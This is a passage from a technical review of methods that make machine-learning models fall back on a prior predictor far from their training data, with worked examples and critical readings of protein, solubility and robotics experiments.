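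The right amount of noise is hard to choose. If it is too small, many altered inputs still resemble the training data, and the network becomes uncertain where it has good data. If it is too large, the altered inputs may not cover the region just outside the data, where Grogan and colleagues found their ensemble overconfident. Beyond the altered inputs, the uncertainty again depends on how the network extrapolates. For proteins, random mutations would be a natural substitute for noise, since they produce the kind of input the network will later score.

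Random noise also gives little protection against deliberately altered inputs. The variance depends on the input, as the prediction does, so an attacker can search for small changes to the input that lower it. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that tiny changes to images can make a classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without reducing its accuracy. The attack worked on deep ensembles and dropout as well as on single networks. If the network's prediction is already wrong, an attacker could give it most of the weight in a blend by lowering the variance alone.

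## What other designs make a model fall back on a prior?

Several other designs also return a model's predictions to a prior where its data run out. Most of them fit one formula. The model adds a correction $c(x)$ to the prior predictor's output $m(x)$, and a factor $w(x)$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the correction far from the data:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = m(x) + w(x)\,c(x)$$

The precision-weighted blend also fits this formula. Its correction is the gap between the network's prediction and the prior's, and $w$ is the network's share of the blend. In other designs, $w$ comes from a kernel, an estimate of how much data lies nearby, or the distance to the training set. The designs also differ in whether the model can learn from its data that the prior predictor is biased.

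### Gaussian processes with an informative mean function

A Gaussian process starts from its mean function $m(x)$ and adds a correction learned from the data. For training inputs $X$ with labels $y$, its prediction at a new input is

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)\,\big[K + \sigma_0^2 I\big]^{-1}\,\big(y - m(X)\big)$$

Here $k(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, $K$ holds the kernel values between the training inputs, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the noise variance. The residual $y - m(X)$ is each label minus the mean function's prediction. If the kernel decays with distance, every entry of $k(x,X)$ goes to zero far from the data, so the correction vanishes and the process returns to its prior, as *Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Optimization for High Precision Experiments* (2022) notes.

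Users commonly set a Gaussian process's mean function to zero for simplicity, according to *Mixing Data-Driven and Physics-Based Constitutive Models using Uncertainty-Driven Phase Fields* (2025). The process then falls back on zero. To make it fall back on physics, a user can set the mean function to a physical model's output instead. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) does this and reports that it describes the paper's data more reliably than means that contain no physics. It also describes a popular alternative, residual modeling, which subtracts the physical model's output from the labels and fits a zero-mean process to the remainder. If the physical model and the kernel are fixed, the two methods give identical predictions once the user adds the physics back, because the prediction formula uses the labels only through $y - m(X)$.

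Suppose a simulator predicts 5 everywhere, and a noiseless measurement at one input gives 8, so the residual is 3. With the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the measured input, the Gaussian process predicts $5 + 3\exp(-d^2/2)$, which returns to the simulator's prediction of 5 as $d$ grows.

| Distance $d$ | Share of the residual kept | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
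| 0 | 100% | 8.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 6.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.41 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1% | 5.03 | 1.00 |

If the measurement is noisy, the process keeps only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma_0^2)$ of the residual at $d = 0$, where $s^2$ is the prior variance. This is the network share from the blend, with the measurement in the network's place, so the two methods do the same calculation at the measured input but differ at other inputs.

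The Gaussian process learns the prior's error and corrects predictions at nearby inputs, whereas the blend can only reduce the prior's weight. Suppose a simulator gets the complicated shape of a function right but is too high by 2 everywhere. A Gaussian process only has to learn the constant correction −2, and a few measurements can correct the simulator over a wide region if the kernel decays slowly. In a blend, the network has to learn the whole shape from the labels. Where the network's weight is one half, the blend is too high by 1 even if the network is exactly right.

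The correction can also make predictions worse. If the simulator in the table's example were exactly right at a distance of 1, the process would still predict 6.82 there instead of 5. How far such an error spreads depends on the kernel's length scale, which is 1 here. With a length scale of 2, the process would keep 88% of the residual at that distance. Without noise, the prior variance $s^2$ cancels out of the prediction, so the stated uncertainty can be wrong by any factor without changing the prediction. The length scale matters most here, much as the network's variance does in a blend.

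A mean function can have adjustable parameters. In *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022), the mean is the output of a physical model with unknown physical parameters. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a polymer-mixing experiment whose mean came from Flory–Huggins theory, a standard account of when polymers mix. The experimenters trained the theory's parameters and updated the Gaussian process with measurements of each film's cloudiness. Fitting a physical parameter changes the prior predictor everywhere, including far from the data, while the kernel's correction affects only nearby inputs. The same review describes a materials synthesis example in which a simple physical baseline plus a learned residual allowed useful extrapolation beyond the measured region.

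Prior knowledge can also enter a Gaussian process through its kernel, but then the process doesn't fall back on it. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (Truong and Bepler, 2025) introduces PoET-2, a protein language model, and uses it in the kernel of a Gaussian process. The kernel is the product of two others, one comparing PoET-2's internal representations of two proteins and one comparing its scores for them, so two proteins count as closely related only if they are similar in both respects. On 217 datasets of single mutants, the process's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.693 with the measurements, compared with 0.664 for the previous best method. The correlation was lower when the test mutations came from a stretch of the protein with no training data (0.645) than when they were spread at random (0.773).

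Far from every measured protein, this kernel goes to zero and the process returns to its mean function. PoET-2's score has no effect there unless the mean function also includes it. Yet the score is informative even without any measurements of the protein in question. Its rank correlation with the measured values was 0.447 for proteins with five or more mutations. Using the score as the mean function, as in the ProGen example from the first section, would keep that information.

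An exact Gaussian process has to invert the matrix $K$, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 measurements, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. A neural network trained on the residuals doesn't need $K$, but its correction doesn't vanish on its own far from the data. A ReLU network continues its last straight piece there, so the correction can grow without limit unless something else shrinks it.

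### Priors on the network's function during training

One design includes the prior in training. Sun and colleagues proposed such a method, functional variational inference, for Bayesian neural networks in 2019. Its training objective rewards fit to the data and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution over functions and a Gaussian process prior.

However, this divergence is infinite for most priors of interest. A network with a million weights can produce only a family of functions with at most a million dimensions, while a typical Gaussian process spreads its probability over infinitely many dimensions. The process therefore gives that family zero probability, and the divergence is infinite whenever one distribution puts its probability where the other has none. For the same reason, the divergence between a distribution confined to a line and a Gaussian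 spread over a plane is infinite. In practice, users have to estimate a finite substitute, which is hard to do well.

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, avoid the divergence. They train a single network $f$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid f(x_i)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(f(C) - m(C)\big)^\top K(C,C)^{-1}\,\big(f(C) - m(C)\big)$$

The first term measures fit to the labels. The second penalizes departures from the prior's mean function $m$ at a set $C$ of unlabeled inputs, called context points. Each training step draws new context points at random. Away from the training data, only the penalty acts, and it pulls the network toward $m$.

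The kernel determines the penalty for each departure from the prior mean. Take two context points with a prior variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. If the network is above the mean by 1 at both points, the penalty is 0.53. If it is above by 1 at one point and below by 1 at the other, the penalty is 10. Because the penalty for a smooth departure is small, the network can learn that a prior is too low across a whole region, as a Gaussian process can.

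After training, Cinquin and colleagues fit a Laplace approximation with the same prior, using a much larger set of context points. They drop directions in weight space until the variance at each context point is no larger than the prior's, because small numerical errors in the fit can otherwise make the variance extremely large.

The prior mean could be a simulator, but in their tests on scientific data they put the prior knowledge into the kernel instead. For monthly carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, the kernel encoded features such as the yearly cycle. For ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, estimated from drifting buoys, it encoded physical properties of the flow. The table gives the mean squared errors.

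| Method | Carbon dioxide | Ocean currents |
|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | 0.0169 |
| Functional variational inference | 38.38 | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary Laplace approximation | 28.26 | 0.0320 |
| Gaussian process | 35.66 | 0.0131 |

FSP-Laplace improved the uncertainty estimates on the ocean data more than it improved accuracy. Its average log-likelihood (higher is better) was 0.28, compared with −35 for functional variational inference and about −127,000 for the ordinary Laplace approximation. On the carbon dioxide data, however, the Gaussian process had the best log-likelihood, because all the networks misjudged the scale of the noise.

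FSP-Laplace works best with few input dimensions. The context points should cover every input on which someone might use the model, which is easy when the input is a single number but hard when it is an image or a protein. A grid with ten points per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. The choice of points greatly affected the results of Cinquin and colleagues' image tests. A network trained on pictures of clothing identified unfamiliar images with 99.4% accuracy when the context points were pictures of Japanese characters, but with only 79.7% when they were random noise, slightly below the ordinary Laplace approximation's 80.1%. Cinquin and colleagues also say it is unclear how to find good priors on functions for high-dimensional inputs like these.

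*laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) follows up on FSP-Laplace by including it in a software library. The paper plots the method's predictions for a sine curve, but the comparison is only visual. On the same curve, the ordinary Laplace approximation's negative log-likelihood ranged from 0.45 to 4.36, depending only on how the researchers approximated the curvature, set the noise and prior strength, and turned uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about predictions.

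### Random functions as a prior

Randomized prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, also put a prior on functions into a network, but this prior contains no knowledge about the answers. Each member of an ensemble is the sum of two networks:

$$f_k(x) = g_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

The network $p_k$ has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only $g_k$, so that the sum fits the labels.

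Suppose three members have random functions with the values −2, 0 and 2 at a training input whose label is 1. Their trainable parts learn 3, 1 and −1, so all three members predict 1. At a distant input, suppose the random functions have the same values but the trainable parts output 0. The members now predict −2, 0 and 2, and this disagreement indicates that data are missing. Ordinary ensembles have no such built-in source of disagreement. The random functions don't guarantee disagreement, though, because the trainable parts also extrapolate and could cancel the differences by chance.

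Random functions cancel out when averaged over many ensemble members, so they supply only a spread. An external prior predictor, such as a simulator, supplies a value to fall back on. A user could combine the two by estimating the network's variance from an ensemble with random functions and using that variance to blend the network with a simulator.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation this idea requires by adding a small network, the epinet, to one large network. The epinet takes the large network's features and a random vector $z$ as inputs, and it contains a trainable part and a fixed random part. Each new $z$ gives a different prediction, so one large network can take the place of many. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the combination predicted several labels jointly better than an ensemble of 100 networks, with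 fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet barely changed predictions for single images. The network that Wang-Henderson and colleagues used in 2025 to search for drugs, described in an earlier section, is of this type. Because the epinet depends on the large network's features, feature collapse can still keep it from distinguishing an unusual input from familiar ones.

### Counting evidence

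The size of a sample is another natural measure of how much to trust it. A poll of 1,000 people should move a prior belief further than a poll of 10. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, apply this to single predictions. For every input, their model outputs a prediction $\chi(x)$ and an amount of evidence $n(x)$, as if it had seen $n(x)$ observations there. The user chooses a prior prediction $\chi_{\mathrm{prior}}$ and its weight $n_{\mathrm{prior}}$, also counted in observations. The model then combines them:

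$$\chi_{\mathrm{post}}(x) = \frac{n_{\mathrm{prior}}\,\chi_{\mathrm{prior}} + n(x)\,\chi(x)}{n_{\mathrm{prior}} + n(x)}$$

Suppose the prior predicts 0 with a weight of one observation, and the network predicts 10. If the network has 99 observations' worth of evidence, the combined prediction is 9.9. With one observation's worth it is 5, and with a hundredth of one it is about 0.1.

This is closely related to the precision-weighted blend. If each observation has noise variance $\sigma_0^2$, the average of $n$ observations has variance $\sigma_0^2/n$. If the network's variance is $\sigma_0^2/n$ and the prior's is $\sigma_0^2/n_{\mathrm{prior}}$, precision weighting gives the network a share of $n/(n+n_{\mathrm{prior}})$, as above.

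The two methods treat disagreement differently, however. For a Gaussian outcome, $\chi$ contains both the mean and the average squared outcome, and the rule averages both. If the network predicts 10 and the prior predicts 0, each with a noise variance of 1 and a weight of one observation, the combined noise variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10^2 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0^2 + 1) - 5^2 = 26$$

The model thus predicts a wide distribution when the network and prior disagree, like the mixture in an earlier section and unlike the precision-weighted blend. But the extra variance appears as noise even when it comes from one of the two predictions being wrong.

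The evidence comes from the density of the training data. Training produces three connected parts:

1. An encoder, which turns the input into a short list of features $z$.
2. A linear layer, which computes $\chi(x)$ from the features.
3. A normalizing flow, a network that estimates probability densities, which computes how common those features are in the training data. The evidence is this density times a constant.

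A probability density has to integrate to one, so raising it at the training points lowers it elsewhere. The constant fixes the total certainty that the model distributes over the feature space. Training requires no unfamiliar examples, and each prediction takes a single pass through the network.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that for a ReLU encoder, the evidence goes to zero as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, so the model returns to its prior. The proof assumes that the density has bounded derivatives and that the features keep responding independently to the input in every linear region. The guarantee applies only in the limit of very large distances, and at moderate distances feature collapse can still give an unfamiliar protein nearly as much evidence as a familiar one.

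The density also doesn't directly measure the size of the errors. Doubling the budget constant would double the evidence everywhere and raise a network share of one half to two thirds, without changing the network's accuracy. The published method uses one prior for all inputs. Using a simulator as the prior would require letting $\chi_{\mathrm{prior}}$ vary with the input, which the formula allows. The model could then outweigh a biased simulator but still would not correct its bias.

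### Gates

A gate switches off or scales down the learned part of a model when the input looks unfamiliar. The simplest gate uses the network if its uncertainty is below a threshold and the prior predictor otherwise. A smooth gate reduces the network's weight gradually.

A threshold loses surprisingly little accuracy if the variances are right. With independent, unbiased errors, always using the better of two predictors gives a mean squared error at most twice that of the best blend. The worst case is two equally good predictors: if both have variance 1, the threshold gives an error of 1 and the blend 0.5. With variances of 25 and 1, the threshold gives 1 and the blend 0.96. When a threshold selects the prior, it also removes the network's influence completely, whereas a blend that gives the network a 4% share still includes 4% of its error, however large.

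One drawback is that the prediction jumps at the limit. If the network predicts 10 and the prior predicts 0, two nearly identical inputs on either side of the limit get predictions that differ by 10. The limit is also hard to choose.

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of gate in planning problems where an agent has to infer its situation partly from images. In one problem, a car decides whether to cross an intersection. A network takes a picture of the traffic light and gives each color a probability. The car multiplies these probabilities by its earlier belief and rescales the result to sum to one.

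If the network's uncertainty $u$ exceeds a limit, usually 0.1, the threshold gate replaces the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution. Multiplying by a uniform distribution changes nothing, so the car in effect ignores the picture and falls back on its earlier belief and its other sensors. The weighted gate instead uses

$$u \cdot \text{uniform} + (1-u)\cdot\text{network}$$

as long as $u$ is below 0.5, and the uniform distribution above that.

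To simplify, suppose that the light is either green or red, and that the car's earlier belief in green is 30%. The network gives green a probability of 90%, with an uncertainty of 0.3. Without a gate, the car's belief in green rises to 79%. The weighted gate changes the network's 90% to 78%, which raises the belief to 60%. The threshold gate leaves the belief at 30%. The weighted gate also has a jump at an uncertainty of 0.5, where the network's weight drops from half to zero.

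The table shows the average reward with clean images in two of the problems. In the second problem, an agent moves through a grid of 25 cells and recognizes each cell by its type of flower.

| Use of the images | Intersection | Flower grid |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Threshold gate | −4.47 | 52.3 |
| Weighted gate | −4.11 | 56.5 |
| Images ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 |

On clean images, the gates had few bad predictions to block and discarded some useful ones. Schäfers and colleagues then added enough noise to reduce the network's accuracy to about 40%. At the intersection, stricter thresholds helped when most images were noisy, but in the flower grid, using no gate worked best. They explain that the network was unsure only among a few kinds of flower, so its prediction was still better than a uniform guess among the 25 cells, which is right 4% of the time. A gate helps only if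 the fallback is better than the prediction it replaces, and high uncertainty doesn't guarantee that.

The weighted gate did well in both problems without tuning. Neither gate could catch confident mistakes, which were common on noisy pictures of traffic lights. At the intersection, measuring uncertainty as one minus the highest class probability did significantly worse than using Monte Carlo dropout or the entropy of the prediction.

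### A gate on a learned correction

A gate can also scale a correction to a physical model, so the combined model can correct a biased prior near the data and still return to it elsewhere. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, used this design in a simulator at Sony AI to train a robot that plays against professionals. Training on the real robot would be too expensive and dangerous. Balls can travel at 35 meters per second and spin at 1,000 radians per second. A skilled opponent looks for shots that the robot handles badly, so an error in an unusual part of the simulation can lose the robot points repeatedly.

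The most difficult part is the moment when the ball hits the racket. Conti and colleagues start with a physical model that treats the hit as an instantaneous collision at a single point, with five parameters fitted to data. A neural network then predicts how far the real ball's velocity and spin will differ from the physical model's prediction. Its inputs are the ball's velocity and spin relative to the racket and the place where the ball lands on it. The final velocity is

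$$\hat{v} = \hat{v}_{\mathrm{physics}} + \beta(x)\,\Delta v$$

where $\Delta v$ is the network's correction, and the formula for spin is the same. The factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. To compute it, Conti and colleagues group the training data into clusters, measure the distance from the new input to the nearest cluster center, and let $\beta$ decay exponentially with that distance. For a hit unlike any in the data, the correction fades and the physical model remains.

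This gate doesn't depend on an estimate of the network's uncertainty, so it can close even when the network is overconfident. The network outputs a standard deviation for each correction, but $\beta$ doesn't use it. But distance is only a rough guide to error. In the published formula, $\beta$ depends on velocity and spin but not on where the ball hits the racket, although the predictions get much worse for hits far from the center. Conti and colleagues suggest improving the uncertainty estimates across the racket's surface in future work.

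On data from 277 games, including about 11,000 racket hits, the simulator's median error in where the ball would land was 0.15 meters, compared with 0.37 meters for a standard set of physical models from 2011. The improvement comes from all the new physics models together, including better models of the ball's flight and the racket. No test compared the simulator with and without $\beta$, so the result doesn't show how much the fallback contributed. A later section covers similar gates in climate models and robot controllers.

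### Comparing the designs

In this table, correcting a biased prior means learning the prior's error from data and applying the correction to nearby inputs.

| Design | Changes to training | Main cost | Corrects a biased prior? | Dependence on the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-weighted blend (fv-BNN) | None | An ensemble or a Laplace approximation | No, only outvotes it | High: the variance sets the network share |
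| Gaussian process with a mean function | Replaces the network | A suitable kernel, and a matrix that grows with the square of the data | Yes, near the data | Indirect: the kernel sets both the prediction and the variance |
| FSP-Laplace | Adds a penalty at context points | A suitable kernel, and context points that cover the input space | Yes, near the data | Low for the prediction, which depends on the kernel and context points |
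| Randomized prior functions | Add a fixed random network to each member | An ensemble or an epinet | No external prior to correct | They supply an estimate and don't use one |
| Natural Posterior Network | New loss and a density model | One normalizing flow | No, only outvotes it | High: the estimated density sets the weight |
| Threshold gate | None | An uncertainty estimate and a limit | No, switches to it | High near the limit, none elsewhere |
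| Distance gate on a correction | Trains the network on residuals | Clusters of the training data | Yes, near the data | None: distance sets the weight |

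## How much does blending improve scientific predictions?

On three scientific datasets, blending reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE) of a deep ensemble by 2% to 36%. Much of this gain probably comes from having a suitable prior predictor rather than from weighting it by uncertainty. In direct comparisons, uncertainty-based weights have improved predictions little over tuned fixed weights, and have sometimes made them worse.

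### The 2022 experiments on proteins and solubility

Nisonoff and colleagues tested the fv-BNN on two proteins and on the solubility of drug-like molecules. They used ensembles of five networks and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data.

The researchers used 80% of the 3,000 green fluorescent protein sequences, all within two mutations of the natural protein, for training and 20% for validation. They tested on the other 48,714 sequences. For GB1, they drew 500 sequences within two mutations, divided them in the same way, and tested on all the other variants. For solubility, they used 60% of the molecules for training and validation, and split the data by scaffold so that the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules.

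The protein experiments used two priors, both of which predict zero, meaning no function, for every protein. The constant prior has the same variance for all proteins, while the stability prior has one variance for proteins that Rosetta rates as stable and another for those it rates as unstable. For solubility, the prior was a rescaled version of the Solubility Forecast Index.

The table gives the RMSE and, in brackets, the log-likelihood. Stacking, a rival method, mixes the two predictions with fixed weights.

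| Method | Fluorescence | GB1 binding | Solubility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.02 (−8.33) | 0.65 (−1.00) | 1.89 (−2.39) |
| Ensemble | 1.02 (−5.73) | 0.59 (−0.91) | 1.71 (−2.06) |
| Blend, constant prior | 0.96 (−1.82) | 0.48 (−0.73) | not applicable |
| Blend, stability prior or solubility index | 0.85 (−1.53) | 0.38 (−0.57) | 1.67 (−2.04) |
| Stacking, same prior as the row above | 1.03 (−8.61) | 0.68 (−1.09) | misprinted (−2.35) |

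The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that a model gives to the measured values. Higher is better, and an increase of 1 means the density is about 2.7 times as high.

Every blend beat the ensemble on both measures. The constant prior reduced the RMSE by 6% on fluorescence and 19% on GB1, and the stability prior reduced it by 17% and 36%. On solubility, the reduction was only 2%. In a paired test of the stability-prior blend against the ensemble, Nisonoff and colleagues found a p-value of 0.001 on both proteins. That is the smallest value possible with ten splits, so the blend won all ten. However, the ten test sets for each protein are almost identical. The test therefore shows that the result doesn't depend on the particular training sequences drawn, but not that it would hold for other proteins.

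The two protein priors differ only in their variances, so comparing them tests whether input-dependent weights help. Suppose the network predicts 0.8 ± 0.3 for two proteins. A constant prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 pulls both predictions toward zero, to 0.59. A stability prior might have a standard deviation of 1 for a stable protein and 0.1 for an unstable one, which gives 0.73 and 0.08. The stability prior reduced the error on both datasets, but some of the gain may come from pulling predictions harder toward zero overall. If Rosetta rates most of the test proteins as unstable, the small variance for them moves most predictions nearly to zero.

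### How good was the ensemble's uncertainty?

The log-likelihoods allow a rough check on the ensemble's uncertainty. If a model has an RMSE of $r$ and states a standard deviation of $r$ for every prediction, its log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\big(2\pi e\,r^2\big)$$

On fluorescence, the ensemble scored −5.73, whereas a constant standard deviation equal to its RMSE of 1.02 would have scored −1.44. The ensemble was badly overconfident, since a model with the same errors would score −5.73 if its standard deviation were 0.29 everywhere. The ensemble came much closer to the constant standard deviation's score on GB1 (−0.91 against −0.89) and on solubility (−2.06 against −1.96). No method in the table beats a constant standard deviation of the right size, but that size is calculated from the test data and so wouldn't be known in advance.

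This overconfidence may explain why the constant prior helped much less on fluorescence than on GB1.

The improvement in log-likelihood on fluorescence is also hard to attribute to the weighting. With the constant prior, the log-likelihood rose from −5.73 to −1.82, but the RMSE fell by only 6%. If the predicted standard deviation had stayed at 0.29, the smaller errors would have raised the log-likelihood only to about −5.0. Blending never increases the epistemic variance, so one possible explanation for the remaining improvement is that the blend used a larger estimate of the noise variance. Such an estimate can come from the validation error, which would increase if blending pulled predictions toward zero near the training data, where many proteins work.

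### Would predicting zero do as well?

Nisonoff and colleagues' tables have no row for the prior alone. This omission matters most for GB1, where almost all variants bind poorly and both priors predict zero.

The GB1 measurements come from *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2016), which measured fitness, a combination of stability and binding, on a scale where the natural protein scores 1. Only 2.4% of the mutants scored higher. *Machine learning-assisted directed protein evolution with combinatorial libraries* (2019) reports that the highest score was 8.76 and that 19.7% of the variants scored exactly zero. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) reports that 97.3% of variants score below 0.88, a tenth of the maximum, and 99.3% score below 2.63, three tenths of the maximum.

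Given these shares, the RMSE of predicting zero everywhere must lie between 0.25, if every variant were at the bottom of its range, and 1.13, if every variant were at the top. The best blend's RMSE of 0.38 falls between these limits, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether the network contributed anything.

The blend may also have been predicting close to zero for most variants because its scores barely varied between splits. The ensemble's RMSE had a standard error of 0.02 across the ten splits, because each split trained it on different sequences. With the stability prior, the standard errors of the RMSE, the mean absolute error and the log-likelihood all rounded to 0.00. Predicting zero everywhere would vary just as little, since it doesn't depend on the training data.

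Nisonoff and colleagues' choice of GB1 training data also favors a zero prior. They made sure half of the 500 sequences had a fitness above 0.5, although such variants are rare in the test set. A network that drifts toward its training average will therefore predict values much too high for most of the test set. Almost any method that lowers its predictions would help, whether or not it used the network's uncertainty.

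Prior knowledge can also help without any weighting or uncertainty estimate. *Overcoming extrapolation challenges of deep learning by incorporating physics* gives networks biophysical quantities as extra inputs, lets them learn how to use these, and tests the networks on mutations at positions that never varied in training. For a convolutional network, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.05 to 0.43 on GB1 and from 0.15 to 0.69 on green fluorescent protein. The gains were smaller on two other proteins, Ube4b and Bgl3, where it rose from about 0.1 to between 0.21 and 0.31.

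### Stacking with fixed weights

Nisonoff and colleagues included stacking to test whether the fv-BNN does more than combine two predictors. Stacking fits a linear regression to the validation data:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = a + b\,\mu_{\mathrm{net}}(x) + c\,\mu_{\mathrm{prior}}(x)$$

The three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every input, so the prior counts no more where the network is uncertain.

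Stacking was a weak baseline on the proteins. The constant prior predicts zero everywhere, so its coefficient $c$ has no effect and the regression can only shift and rescale the network's predictions. The regression was also fitted on proteins within two mutations of the natural one, where the network is accurate. On GB1, stacking had an RMSE of 0.69, worse than the ensemble's 0.59 without it. Beating stacking here shows that weights fitted near the data fail far from it, but it doesn't show that the weights have to depend on uncertainty.

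Solubility is a fairer comparison, because the Solubility Forecast Index gives different predictions for different molecules. The published table gives stacking an RMSE of 1.01 and a mean absolute error of 1.13, which is impossible because an RMSE can never be smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions. In the appendix, the test of whether the fv-BNN had a lower RMSE than stacking has a p-value of 1.000, so stacking had the lower RMSE in all ten splits. Stacking's true RMSE must therefore be at least 1.13 and below the fv-BNN's 1.67. The 1.01 could be a misprint for 1.61.

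The two methods did not differ significantly in mean absolute error (1.12 for the blend and 1.13 for stacking, p = 0.246), but the blend had a clearly better log-likelihood (−2.04 against −2.35). On solubility, the blend's input-dependent weights therefore gave more realistic uncertainties but a higher squared error. The squared error may be higher partly because the blend can only move each prediction toward the prior's, while stacking can correct a consistent error in the network, such as predictions that are all too extreme.

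### How much could input-dependent weights add?

How much an uncertainty-based weight can improve on a fixed one depends on the mix of test inputs. Suppose the prior's error variance is 1 everywhere, while the network's is 0.01 near its training data and 25 far from it. Suppose also that all errors are independent and unbiased. The table compares the best fixed weight for the network with the best weight for each region.

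| Test inputs far from the data | MSE with the best fixed share | MSE with the best share in each region |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 78% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Adapting the network's share to each input helps most when the test set contains many inputs near the training data and many far from it. A fixed share then has to be small to limit errors on the far inputs, so it underuses the network's good predictions on the near ones. When nearly all the inputs are far from the training data, a small fixed share is close to optimal.

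The lower two rows roughly match the protein experiments. The fluorescence training data lie within two mutations of the natural protein, and so does about 22% of the test set. About 99% of the possible GB1 variants have three or four mutations. Adaptive weights could therefore show an advantage on GB1 mainly if the network's uncertainty distinguished good predictions from bad ones among these distant variants.

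The fixed shares in the table have an unrealistic advantage, because choosing them requires knowing the errors far from the data. A share chosen near the data would be 0.99, and its mean squared error far from the data would be 24.5. The main practical advantage of uncertainty weighting is that it can lower the share far from the data without measurements there, although it still needs a value for the prior's variance.

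### A protein harness with adaptive weights

A newer experiment compares an adaptive weight with a tuned fixed one. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction*, combine two sources of information about mutations. One is a protein foundation model, which has learned from a large collection of sequences how likely each amino acid is at each position. The other is an alignment of the protein's relatives, which shows how often each amino acid occurs at the same position in nature. The combined score for an amino acid is

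$$F = (1-\alpha)\,R + \alpha\,E$$

where $R$ is the model's score and $E$ is the alignment's. An earlier version of the method fixed $\alpha$ at 0.8, using validation data. The new version calculates it for each protein and model:

1. Measure how little probability the model gives to the amino acids that the natural protein actually has. Call this $\rho_{\mathrm{WT}}$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Measure how much the model and the alignment disagree about which amino acids fit each position. Call this $\rho_{\mathrm{corr}}$, on the same scale.
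3. Measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the 20 amino acids. This is the normalized entropy $H$, which is 1 when all 20 are equally likely.
4. Combine the three as $\rho = (1-H)\,\rho_{\mathrm{WT}} + H\,\rho_{\mathrm{corr}}$.
5. Convert $\rho$ into $\alpha$, allowing for the fact that the two sets of scores vary by different amounts.

For example, if $H = 0.5$, $\rho_{\mathrm{WT}} = 0.4$ and $\rho_{\mathrm{corr}} = 0.35$, then $\rho$ is 0.375. If the model's scores vary five times as much as the alignment's, $\alpha$ is 0.75. It is this large mostly because it compensates for the smaller variation in the alignment's scores.

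This differs from the fv-BNN in three ways. All mutations of one protein share the same $\alpha$, so the weight can't increase for the mutations with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Entropy doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because it can also be high when a position tolerates many amino acids. The foundation model was probably trained on many of the same relatives, so the two sources are likely to share errors.

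The full harness also corrects for amino acids that the model favors everywhere and uses the protein's predicted structure. With six versions of the ProSST model, it reached an average rank correlation of 0.556 on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments. This was 0.038 above the best method on the official leaderboard and 0.031 above the same six models without the harness.

Only a small part of the improvement comes from adapting the weight. Tan and colleagues compared the two weighting rules on a single ProSST model, before applying the other corrections. The table shows the gain in average rank correlation over the model alone.

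| Benchmark | Fixed weight of 0.8 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| ProteinGym (217 experiments) | 0.0136 | 0.0176 |
| VenusMutHub (905 experiments) | 0.0216 | 0.0211 |
| VenusViroHub (89 experiments) | 0.0188 | 0.0192 |

The adaptive weight gained only 0.004 on ProteinGym, a statistically clear advantage but about 15% of what the whole harness added to this model. It made no detectable difference on the other two benchmarks. With a second model, SaProt, it gained 0.003 on ProteinGym, which was not distinguishable from zero.

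The exact weight hardly matters within a wide range. On 21 validation experiments, the alignment alone had a rank correlation of 0.409 and the ProSST model alone 0.557. Fixed weights between 0.6 and 0.9 all gave 0.567 to 0.574, and the adaptive weight gave 0.577. Adding the alignment to ProSST at a fixed weight therefore raised the correlation by up to 0.017, and adapting the weight added about 0.003 more.

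The correction for favored amino acids also has an adaptive strength, between 0 and 1. The adaptive version improved all 71 model setups on ProteinGym, compared with 43 when the correction was applied at full strength to every protein. For the ProSST model, however, proteins with a stronger correction did not gain more from it (the rank correlation between strength and gain was 0.016), so the benefit may come mainly from using a weaker correction on average, which a fixed strength below 1 could also provide.

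The harness does have one uncertainty-based weight that varies within a protein. It shrinks a mutation's predicted effect toward zero where confidence in the predicted structure is below the protein's average. For the same ProSST model, this weight added 0.0045 on ProteinGym. Once the harness also accounted for each position's exposure to water, the weight added only 0.0014, a gain no longer clearly different from zero.

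### Trusting a learned image in a CT scan

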